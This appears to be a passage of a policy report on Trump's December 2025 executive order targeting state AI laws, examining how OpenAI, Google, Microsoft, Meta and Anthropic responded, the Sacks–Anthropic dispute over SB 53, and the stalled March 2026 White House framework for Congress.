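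If the task force sued California over SB 53, OpenAI's footnote would not bind the Justice Department or the court. The department could argue that the law burdens interstate commerce. The footnote would be irrelevant to that claim, because the dormant commerce clause can invalidate a state law without any act of Congress. If the department argued that an existing federal regulation preempts SB 53, a judge would independently interpret the regulation and the statute that authorized it.

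States also do not need OpenAI's help to show that a president alone cannot preempt their laws. Their lawyers would cite the Constitution and Supreme Court decisions, and OpenAI's comment to the White House would add very little.

The footnote could matter a bit more in a dispute over agency rules, a route to preemption that Lehane's wording leaves out. If the FCC adopted a disclosure standard for AI developers, a state could point out in a brief that OpenAI, which had good reason to want a faster route than legislation, had told the government that preemption "will require" an act of Congress. A judge would still probably give the statement almost no weight compared with the text of the FCC's governing statute.

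The footnote offers no protection against the order's funding threats, because a state can drop a bill to keep its broadband money without losing a preemption case.

The footnote would be most awkward for OpenAI itself, because opponents would quote Lehane's sentence if the company ever argued in court that the order had displaced a state law. OpenAI appears never to have made that argument. State legislators can also quote the sentence to industry lobbyists who tell them the order has made a bill pointless.

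## Google, Microsoft and Meta: the same goal, little said about the order

Google, like OpenAI, asked the White House in March 2025 to support a federal law that would override state AI laws. Meta complained about state rules in the same round of public comments. In June, a trade group that includes Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied Congress for the ten-year moratorium. All three therefore had an obvious interest in Trump's order, but none seems to have commented on it publicly.

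Two web searches and a news search found no comments on the order from Google, Microsoft or Meta. The searches did not cover Google or Meta individually, or the draft order that leaked in November, so they could have missed a statement. Google and Meta did not immediately respond to the BBC on the day of the signing, and the BBC article by Hoskins and Jamali did not mention Microsoft.

### What each company had asked for

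Google made the clearest request. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation* (2025), submitted for the AI Action Plan, the company urged the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It called this "properly a federal prerogative" and, like OpenAI, wanted legislation. Unlike OpenAI, it did not tie the request to taking part in federal testing.

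It is unclear how many state laws Google had in mind. Laws that "affect" frontier models could include Colorado's, since a business might use such a model to screen job applicants. But in its summary, Google complained only about state laws on "frontier AI development". For everyday uses of AI, it wanted governments to build on each sector's existing rules. By August, Google, OpenAI and Meta were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

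Google said little in March about what would replace the state laws. In a later paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, it suggested that federal policymakers consider a "frontier AI regulatory organization". For less capable models, it saw no need for new federal regimes that duplicate or conflict with existing law.

Microsoft asked for less in its own name. PYMNTS's summary of the submissions, *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, lists Microsoft's requests on electricity, government data, workforce training and deepfake fraud, but none on state AI laws. The summary is short and may have left out a minor request. Still, in *Winning the AI Race*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), gave the Senate Commerce Committee a similar list on May 8. His three priorities were innovation, wider use of AI across the economy and exports to allies. Later that month,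 the House passed its budget bill with the moratorium in it.

Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS. But most of its submission defended "open" models like its own Llama, which anyone can download, as Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported. Meta had still not publicized its proposals two days after the deadline for comments, when *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the requests of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

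Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training AI on copyrighted data is fair use, meaning developers would not need the copyright holders' permission. So Meta had no objection in principle to getting a contested legal position from the president instead of Congress, but the order it is known to have requested was about copyright, not state laws.

### Pichai spoke before the signing

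Reporters connect Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with the order more often than anyone else at these three companies. He discussed state AI laws on "Fox News Sunday" on November 30, 2025 (TechDator, 2025), eleven days after the draft leaked and eleven days before Trump signed the final version.

Pichai said more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures, and he asked how companies could cope with such varied rules while competing with China. He wanted the country to "get the balance right", according to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*. His argument for a national standard closely resembled the one Trump would soon make.

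Some later coverage presented the interview as a reaction to the order. IBTimes UK's *Trump Moves to Block State AI Laws* (2025) described the White House's case for the order and then reported that Pichai had "echoed the sentiment, saying it will help tech companies expand overseas". Pichai gave the interview before Trump signed the order, so he could not have been responding to it. The claim about expanding overseas looks like a garbled version of his worry about global competition. The article also misdates the signing to December 14.

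Pichai's reported remarks concern the state bills. He might have had the leaked draft in mind, since it had been in the news for more than a week, but his remarks fit at least as well with House Republicans' effort, still under way at the time, to attach preemption to the defense bill.

### Brad Smith praised a different order

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly welcomed a June 2026 Trump executive order on advanced models and cybersecurity, calling it an important step. Nolan (2026) explained in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* that the order set up a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models before release. The June order did not create the lawsuits or funding threats against states, which date from December 2025.

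Smith was less happy with the administration a month later. He told Nolan that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses can't plan without rules. His complaint came after the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and officials pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another. Smith thought the government had been right to act on the security risk but lacked suitable tools. In these remarks, he did not address whether Trump should sue California.

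They do show that Smith was willing to praise or criticize the White House in public. He had also praised several of Trump's orders in his Senate testimony, including ones on environmental permitting, skilled trades and AI education. This makes his apparent silence on the December order slightly more interesting. However, the orders he praised in 2025 helped Microsoft build data centers or find workers without threatening any state, so praising them carried little risk.

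### How a company can back a measure without speaking

In June 2025, the trade association INCOMPAS lobbied for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules on behalf of members that included Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Its chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, publicly called the moratorium "the right policy at the right time for American leadership" and cited the race with China.

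The Financial Times asked all four companies about the lobbying, and none would comment, AppleInsider reported. This way, a member company can help pay for a campaign while the association's chief executive answers the questions and takes the criticism. If the measure fails, the company has no public endorsement to explain to state legislators.

Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, warned that a lack of AI regulation would "hold us back", according to Tech.co's *Microsoft Scientist*, even though the company was reportedly part of the lobbying effort for the ban. Someone who relied only on named Microsoft employees' public remarks that month might have concluded that the company opposed the ban, but Horvitz may have been speaking for himself.

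Something similar could have happened with the order, but there is less evidence for it. Google helped lead the lobbying before the signing, so it probably cared about the outcome. Bloomberg Government did not name Microsoft or Meta among the leaders of that effort. Meta was also funding super PACs in state elections, which gave it a way to influence state laws without discussing the order.

### What trade-group membership can show

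Reports often treat a trade group's praise as its members' praise. Truthout, for example, wrote that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other lobbying organizations "representing tech giants such as Microsoft and Google celebrated the order". The organizations did celebrate it, but a reader could easily conclude that Microsoft and Google did too.

The available evidence of frontier developers' group memberships predates December 2025 and covers only some groups. A complete list for that month would require the groups' membership rolls from that time.

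| Group | Frontier developers known as members | Date of evidence | Position on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCOMPAS | Google, Meta and Microsoft | June 2025 | Lobbied for the ten-year moratorium |
| Chamber of Progress | Google | August 2025 | Urged states not to drive innovation away |
| NetChoice | Google and Meta, through YouTube and Facebook | July 2024 | Praised the order |
| TechNet | Not confirmed | None | Praised the order |

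The NetChoice entry comes from the Supreme Court's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms moderate posts. Google and Meta probably still belonged to NetChoice when Trump signed the order. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI belonged to any of the four groups.

The Moody case also shows why membership is weak evidence. Google and Meta had a strong reason unrelated to AI to support NetChoice, which was defending their platforms in court. They could have kept paying their dues even if they disliked its views on Trump's order. These groups also represent companies with different interests. INCOMPAS's members include energy and law firms, and TechNet's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the group's membership as "diverse".

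A large company may also belong to groups that differ in how much they praise the order. A member of both NetChoice and the more guarded U.S. Chamber of Commerce could point to either group's statement.

Google and Meta's membership in NetChoice is some evidence of how they viewed the order. In October 2025, NetChoice (2025) told the White House that a 50-state patchwork creates "impossible compliance burdens", so its members could have predicted roughly what it would say about an order against state laws. A member that strongly objected could have distanced itself publicly, and neither Google nor Meta appears to have done so. Together with the two companies' requests in March, this suggests that they did not mind the order much. It does not show that they approved of suing states or withholding states' broadband money.

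### Why they may have kept quiet

No one at Google, Microsoft or Meta seems to have explained the silence, and no reporter seems to have found the reason for it. Four explanations are plausible. Reporting supports some of the circumstances they rely on, but not the motives they propose.

The companies may have said little about the order to protect their relations with state governments. Data centers need land, power and local permits. Smith told senators that Microsoft had hired thousands of electricians across the country, including in Arizona, Georgia, Virginia, Washington and Wisconsin, and was working with New Jersey on an AI hub. Several of those states had Democratic governors, who might have resented praise for an order that threatened their funding. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from Microsoft's business interests.

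Doubts about the order's legality may also have discouraged the companies from commenting. Google had asked for legislation, so its lawyers presumably understood the limits on the president's power that Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) described to clients that month. Some of the anonymous business leaders in Fortune's newsletter shared these doubts, but nothing identifies them as executives of these three companies. Legal doubt cannot fully explain complete silence, because a company could have welcomed the goal and asked Congress to act, as the Chamber did, without defending the order's legal theories.

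Reporting on public opinion is better. In the first week of December, Nguyen wrote in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that recent polls showed a large majority of Americans in both parties opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Trump's base was among the most hostile groups. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, devoted a long segment of his "War Room" show to attacking the planned order, and a guest warned that Trump would outrage his supporters if he signed it. The leaked draft had stunned even some advocates of preemption. A technology company had little to gain by volunteering to be the public face of such a policy. But the people Nguyen described as worried about the politics were mostly Republicans and policy experts concerned about Trump, not executives concerned about their companies.

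Finally, the companies may have felt that they had already won. Bloomberg Government called the order a "policy win" for technology leaders who had pressed for preemption, and Hoskins and Jamali also called it a win for the industry. Trade groups were already applauding, so another press release might have added nothing. But Google still did not have the federal law it had asked for, so it had reason to use the occasion to press Congress for one.

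Doug Calidas, a critic of preemption, described the companies' position before the signing differently. He runs government affairs at Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that Brad Carson heads. He told Nguyen there was "a lot of division within the industry". He said the "more sophisticated" lobbyists who had worked in Washington for years, such as Google's and Microsoft's, "know what the art of the possible is", while Sacks and Marc Andreessen, who held the power, refused to compromise.

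If Calidas was right, Google and Microsoft may have kept their distance from the order because they saw it as a clumsy way to pursue a goal they shared. Google's request for legislation limited to frontier models fits this reading. However, Calidas was an opponent describing the other side, and he had an interest in making the people behind the order look isolated. He did not say that either company had objected to it. The two companies had also been less realistic in June, when INCOMPAS pushed for a ten-year moratorium on their behalf. It won only one vote in the Senate two weeks later.

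## Anthropic: a federal standard, but not a ban on state laws without one

Anthropic also wanted one federal standard for frontier AI. It differed from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta mainly in thinking that states should be free to act until that standard existed. It was the only major AI company to openly back SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*.

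### What Anthropic wanted

In June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the proposed ten-year moratorium "too blunt" in a New York Times opinion piece and asked for a federal transparency standard instead, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). That October, he wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the moratorium "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative".

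On September 8, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which was still before the legislature. Anthropic (2025) wrote that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

SB 53 relies on disclosure, which Anthropic preferred to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in the vetoed SB 1047. The company said it already followed the practices SB 53 would require, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar ones. It still wanted the law to require them, because developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with competitors.

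Anthropic also hoped the rules would expand. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the company worried that this threshold might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to publish more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

Amodei repeated the position in his October statement. He called a uniform federal approach "preferable to a patchwork of state laws" but said AI was moving so fast that "we can't wait for Congress to act".

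SB 53 itself combines preemption with safeguards. It sets statewide requirements and prevents cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models. An analysis for the California Assembly lists this preemption among the changes to the bill. Anthropic's position implied that Congress could treat the states in much the same way.

Anthropic spelled out its terms for federal preemption only after Trump had signed the order. In February 2026, it announced a donation to the advocacy group Public First Action and listed among the group's priorities "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). In June, it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that, to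 meet Anthropic's condition, the federal law would have to be at least as rigorous as the company's own new proposal.

That proposal went well beyond disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for government power to block the release of dangerous models. Anthropic therefore wanted more in exchange for preemption in mid-2026 than it had in 2025.

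### The dispute with David Sacks

On October 13, 2025, Anthropic cofounder and head of policy Jack Clark shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

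Sacks seems to have used "regulatory capture" to mean that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. The term usually means that an industry has gained control over its own regulators. Axios observed that the two sides were fighting as much over state rules as over federal ones, although both supported some kind of federal policy.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, an investor, defended Anthropic.

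Amodei published his reply on October 21, and much of it was reassurance. He opened by agreeing with recent remarks on AI by Vice President JD Vance and noted that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan. He listed the company's government work, including a $200 million Pentagon agreement and the use of Claude on classified networks. He also denied that Anthropic's models were unusually biased. Sacks had accused the company of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

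However, Amodei defended Anthropic's support for SB 53 and rejected the argument that state rules could let China take the lead in AI. He considered selling American chips to Chinese data centers more dangerous than "a single state law that only applies to the largest companies".

Some coverage made Anthropic look less isolated than it was. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that the company had joined many other AI companies in opposing the moratorium, but Amodei had written "many other organizations". Google, Meta and Microsoft belonged to a trade group that had lobbied for the moratorium.

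The dispute left Anthropic in an awkward position two months before the signing, because it had federal contracts to protect and the official who had attacked it would become one of the order's main authors. Axios noted that Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president and stayed away from White House technology events. It also wrote that Anthropic's regulatory work might help the company recruit safety-minded researchers but would not win it influence in Trump's Washington.

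### Do state safety laws favor large companies?

Sacks was not alone in suspecting Anthropic's motives. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance had suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors.

The suspicion has some economic logic. Anthropic already evaluated its models for dangerous capabilities and published the results, so a law requiring this would cost it little extra. Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms, as the order's supporters argued, so a large company might accept some regulation because it would burden smaller competitors more.

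Amodei's main answer was that SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, he wrote, and its own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

The threshold is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 hurts start-ups, because most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train a frontier model. A small company that does train one still has some lighter duties under the law, but it probably needs enormous funding to do so.

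The exemption does less to address the worry about what comes next. Other states could copy SB 53 without the exemption, and a successful start-up can outgrow it quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. The company had also said it wanted California's rules to become more demanding, though none of the changes it suggested would have lowered the revenue threshold.

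The content of the laws partly supports both sides. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules through June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Such modest laws are unlikely to crush any company, but they require the least change from the leading companies whose practices they copy.

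If SB 53 gave Anthropic a competitive advantage, it was probably over other large developers that would rather publish less. Anthropic came close to saying so when it praised the bill for "creating a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Such a rule serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but a company that sincerely wanted more disclosure would give the same reason for supporting it. Industry groups opposed the bill, which suggests that it didn't favor established companies in general.

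The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a state regulatory frenzy is much harder to defend. Few of the state AI laws enacted in 2025 concerned frontier models, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 can't explain the others. Axios asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests.

### What Anthropic said about the draft and the order

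The draft order that leaked on November 19 repeated, almost word for word, the regulatory capture accusation that Sacks had made against Anthropic five weeks earlier. The passage, as transcribed in *Rumored Trump EO*, does not name Anthropic, but the draft also attacked the California law that the company had endorsed. Anthropic was very likely the main target.

Anthropic, Amodei and Clark appear to have said nothing publicly about the draft. Several civil society groups criticized it the evening it leaked. One, the Center for Democracy and Technology, said a president "cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop", according to Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*.

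Amodei was in Washington on December 4, one week before the signing, to meet administration officials and senators from both parties. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that he was trying to mend strained relations with the White House. The meetings covered AI policy and export controls, so state laws may well have come up. Publicly, an Anthropic spokesperson said only that the conversations were "productive and substantive" and that it was important for America and its allies to win the AI race.

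Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* lists the White House's cuts to the draft, including its attacks on SB 53 and "regulatory capture". Nobody seems to have reported whether Amodei's visit had anything to do with those two cuts. The White House may simply have wanted a more formal document.

Anthropic and other companies did not immediately respond to the BBC on the day of the signing. Eight days later, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The explanation was not a protest against the order, since the law was due to take effect on January 1 and an executive order could not suspend it. But Anthropic evidently did not treat the order as a reason to wait.

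The February 2026 announcement comes closest to a public response, but it didn't mention the order. Anthropic wrote that "there is no federal framework on the horizon", although Trump had told his advisers two months earlier to draft one. The company either did not expect that draft to become law soon or did not think it would count as a real framework.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he was "grateful to see the Trump administration's Executive Order move incrementally" toward a greater role for government in AI. He was almost certainly referring to that month's order on the voluntary review of frontier models, which Microsoft's Brad Smith also welcomed, rather than the December order, which gives the government no role in checking whether models are safe.

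Anthropic does not seem to have commented on the December order itself. It restated its general view that Congress should not displace state laws without putting federal safeguards in their place. Headlines that describe Anthropic as an opponent of preemption are roughly right about its policy view, but they don't show that it made a statement about the order.

Anthropic may have stayed silent because it feared another fight with Sacks. Amodei's visit to Washington shows that the company wanted better relations just as the White House was preparing the order. In May 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* had argued that influencing Trump's executive orders would have been Anthropic's "best shot", and the company may have preferred to try this in private. But caution does not fully explain the silence, because Anthropic was willing to fund a group that opposed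 the administration's approach to preemption while Trump was still pursuing it. The company also did not criticize the order by name in June 2026, even though Sacks had left his White House post by May, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

### How the order compares with Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic seems never to have published an assessment of the order's provisions, but its general statements indicate which parts it would have had reason to oppose.

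| Part of the order | Does it fit Anthropic's 2025 position? |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits against state AI laws (section 3) | No, because they can begin before any federal standard exists |
| List of onerous state laws (section 4) | Depends on whether the list includes laws like SB 53 |
| Conditions on broadband money and other grants (section 5) | No, because they discourage state laws without replacing them |
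| Federal reporting and disclosure standard (section 6) | Possibly, if the standard is about as demanding as SB 53 |
| FTC statement on "truthful outputs" (section 7) | Mostly unrelated, since SB 53 is about disclosure |
| Recommendation for a federal law (section 8) | Possibly, if the law includes real safeguards |

Congress had not passed a national standard, and Trump and Amodei disagreed mainly about what should happen until it did. Amodei thought states should act in the meantime, while Trump thought officials should hold them back.

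If the task force persuaded a court to strike down SB 53 (see section 3 on the lawsuits), California's disclosure rules would disappear and no federal rules would replace them. Amodei had objected to the moratorium for the same reason. A suit against Colorado's law would raise the same problem in principle, but Anthropic had less at stake there. Its 2025 statements defended state rules on frontier safety, not algorithmic discrimination.

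The grant conditions come even closer to a moratorium, because a state that agreed not to enforce its law while a grant lasted would be accepting a temporary one in return for money. The state could refuse, which makes the conditions milder than what Congress had considered, but it would get no federal safeguards by agreeing.

Anthropic could most easily have welcomed Section 6 of the order. The disclosure standard the FCC was to consider resembles the federal transparency standard Amodei had been requesting since June 2025. If the FCC had applied SB 53's requirements nationally, Anthropic would have got most of what it wanted that year, and other developers would have had one set of rules.

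The order's text in the Federal Register, however, only requires the FCC to decide "whether to adopt" a standard, and it does not specify what developers would have to disclose. A standard that required only a short description of each model could override state rules while giving the public very little information about catastrophic risks.

The order's timetable is also a problem because it allowed the administration to spend five months suing states before the FCC began to consider a replacement. The task force could sue from January 2026, but the FCC did not have to open its proceeding until about June 9, even if the Commerce Department met its own deadline.

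Anthropic wanted, in outline, the kind of law Section 8 describes, one that preempts state rules and sets federal ones, but the order calls for a "minimally burdensome" framework. In 2025, a federal version of SB 53 might have satisfied Anthropic and still fit that description, because its heavier duties would have applied to only a few very large companies. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted mandatory outside testing and government power to stop a release, so neither an FCC disclosure standard nor a federal copy of SB 53 would still have met its conditions.

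## Did the order help or hinder a law from Congress?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all asked for a federal law, though on different terms. The order's lawsuits and funding threats could not create one, so its value to the companies depended partly on whether it made Congress more likely to pass one. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups expected that it would. But the week after the signing, people in the technology lobby were complaining that Trump had made a law harder to pass.

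### What lobbyists told Politico

More than half a dozen people involved in the Washington discussions told Politico that the order had undercut the industry's work on a permanent law, according to Inside Telecom's (2025) rewrite of the article. The AI newsletter Ben's Bites summarized the article similarly, calling the sources tech lobbyists and attributing the setback to "David Sacks' push" for an order.

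Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of three critics who gave their names, said that Sacks had "made it a lot harder" because the fights over preemption had mobilized child safety groups, Republican governors and Republican attorneys general. Carson probably knew that opposition well, but his group often opposes the tech lobby, so his remark is poor evidence of a split within the lobby.

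The other two came from business and doubted that companies could rely on the order. Bilal Zuberi of Red Glass Ventures, an investment firm, said that businesses dislike uncertainty and that any executive order on this subject faced an uncertain future. Dorna Moini, chief executive of the software company Gavel, welcomed the idea of a single rulebook but described the order's effect as "whiplash". Neither is quoted as saying that the order had damaged negotiations in Congress.

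That claim therefore rests mainly on anonymous sources. Inside Telecom identifies none of them as working for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic or xAI, so the article isn't evidence that any frontier developer privately objected to the order. The sources had taken part in the talks and may have known what went wrong. But a lobbyist who has spent months on a failed bill also has a reason to blame someone else, and Sacks was easy to blame by then.

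### The bargain that fell through

Several people involved in the talks on Capitol Hill described a possible deal in which Congress would override state AI laws in exchange for new federal rules on child safety and frontier models. They said the White House had blocked it by refusing to compromise, and they mostly blamed Sacks. "David was unwilling to make that compromise", one told Politico, adding that preemption was now "on life support".

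Inside Telecom garbles the sentence on the deal's terms and doesn't specify which state laws would have been preempted or what frontier developers would have had to do. Still, the outline is close to what some of those developers had requested. OpenAI had offered to cooperate on testing in return for preemption, and Anthropic wanted federal safeguards first. If Politico's sources were right, Sacks rejected a deal closer to both companies' proposals than the order Trump signed. The account doesn't show that either company took part in the talks or would have accepted the deal.

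Sacks promised to "work with Congress", and the order told him to help draft a recommendation for a federal law. He also has a reasonable defense, since Congress was stuck before Trump signed the order. The Senate had removed the moratorium in July. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that on December 2, nine days before the signing, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the annual defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. On this view, the order at least started a process that Congress had failed to start. Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussion *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump’s Order Targeting State AI Laws*, thought that in a way the order put "even more of a spotlight on Congress".

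The signed order can't have defeated a provision that was already failing, but the leaked draft could have helped to defeat it. The draft leaked two weeks before Scalise spoke, in the middle of bipartisan negotiations over the defense bill. Nguyen reported that people saw it as an overly aggressive attempt to concentrate power under Sacks. Several departments would have had to coordinate with him, while agencies with AI expertise would have had no comparable role.

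It is hard to know how much the draft mattered. Republicans such as Senator Hawley objected to preemption itself, and the moratorium had won almost no support in the Senate. A deal with real federal rules might have persuaded some senators, but it apparently never reached a vote, so we don't know who would have backed it.

Trump also seemed less worried than the lobbyists about the lack of a federal law. At a holiday party, he said that even if Congress did nothing, the order was "good for three years and two months", roughly the rest of his term. A company planning for the 2030s could not count on the order lasting that long. And if the White House considered the order an adequate substitute for a law, it had less reason to make concessions to Democrats to get one.

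### The framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the recommendation that the order had called for. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research center, calls it a direct follow-up to the order. The framework is a list of requests to Congress, with no bill text. It covers child safety, electricity costs, copyright, free speech, innovation, job training and, in its last part, state laws.

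The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and named three things that states should not do.

The White House says states should not regulate AI development, which it considers an "inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. This restriction would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

States also should not "unduly burden" people's use of AI for things they could lawfully do without it. For example, an employer is allowed to rank job applicants by hand, so a state that placed heavy extra duties on ranking them with AI could exceed this limit. Colorado's original law raised that kind of question.

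The last prohibition concerns liability. If a criminal used a model to write a scam, a state could not penalize the developer for what the criminal did.

In return, states would keep their zoning powers over data centers and their rules on their own use of AI. They would also keep "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. The scope of this last exception is unclear. The December order had exempted state child safety laws without requiring them to be generally applicable. In the framework, the White House asked Congress to spare "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A court could easily decide that a state law written specifically for companion chatbots is not generally applicable.

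The White House proposed some federal rules to protect children. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages, which could be as simple as getting a parent's confirmation, and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For frontier models, it asked only that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand the models and plan for their risks, including by consulting developers. It did not propose requiring developers to test models, publish safety frameworks or report incidents, and it asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI.

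So the framework contained much of the child safety part of the bargain that Politico's sources had described in December, but very little of the part about frontier AI.

### How well the framework suited each company

Most of the reported praise again came from lobbyists and trade groups. Linda Moore of TechNet said that lawmakers in both parties increasingly recognized the need for a federal framework. Bruce Mehlman, whose lobbying clients include Andreessen Horowitz, called the plan "an important next step", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). The article also quotes lobbyists whose clients include Apple and Waymo, a driverless-car company with the same parent as Google, but they gave their own views of the plan's chances in Congress. It quotes none of the six frontier developers.

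No public response to the framework is known for any of the six. Their earlier requests suggest how much each would have liked it.

| Company | What it had asked for | What the framework offered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state rules on frontier safety for companies that work with federal testers | Broader relief, with no testing required in return |
| Google | Preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, and use of existing rules for everyday AI | Both |
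| Microsoft | Help with electricity, government data, workforce training and deepfake fraud | Recommendations related to all four |
| Meta | Less fragmented rules, and an order declaring that training on copyrighted data is fair use | Preemption, and a statement that such training is lawful, though courts would decide |
| Anthropic | No preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Preemption with almost no safeguards for frontier models |

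Google and Microsoft could find nearly everything they had requested. Meta would also have gained from the limit on liability, because it cannot supervise what people do with its open models. xAI, which was fighting Colorado's law in court by April, had an obvious interest in the limit on state rules about using AI.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Unconditional relief from state laws was commercially attractive, but Lehane had asked in February for a national standard for the most powerful systems, and the White House had not proposed one.

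Anthropic had the strongest reason to object, because under the framework Congress would have removed SB 53 without replacing it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, made nearly the same objection. Politico reported in April that he liked some provisions but could not support "preemption of states without federal standards" (*Trump’s partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill*, 2026).

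### Why the framework stalled

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans could not pass the framework without Democrats. On the day of the framework's release, Speaker Mike Johnson and other House Republicans said they would work "across the aisle" (Salcedo, 2026, *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy*).

The talks do not seem to have got far. Scalise told Politico, "We're working right now amongst Republicans", though he thought Democrats knew what was going on. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said that nobody had shown him a proposal and that he had not spoken to the White House about the plan. Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said talks with the White House were at a "conceptual level".

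The Democrats most likely to help were unhappy too. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, whom Politico described as pro-business, called the plan a "half-measure" without key consumer protections. Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley, found the debate so partisan that he was considering working on something else. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia was open to a law that preempted state rules and set substantial federal ones, but doubted the parties could agree on one soon.

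Republicans also disagreed among themselves. *AI+ Government* (2026), an Axios newsletter published a week after the framework, reported that the rollout had exposed divisions in a party that had appeared united. Joel Richard, one of the lobbyists in Bloomberg Government's article, said Republicans differed over who should be liable for harm caused by AI. He did not think the proposal brought a law any closer in 2026.

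The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) was more hopeful. It argued that the moratorium debate had produced a consensus that preemption must come with a national framework, and that the White House had now begun to fill in the details. The foundation had a point, because the moratorium had come with no federal rules. Sacks had suggested that Congress could pass a version of the framework within a few months. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whom the tech lobby considered the best person to reach a compromise, also called the plan "very helpful". But he thought a bipartisan panel should have worked on AI from the start of that Congress, and he warned that time was running out.

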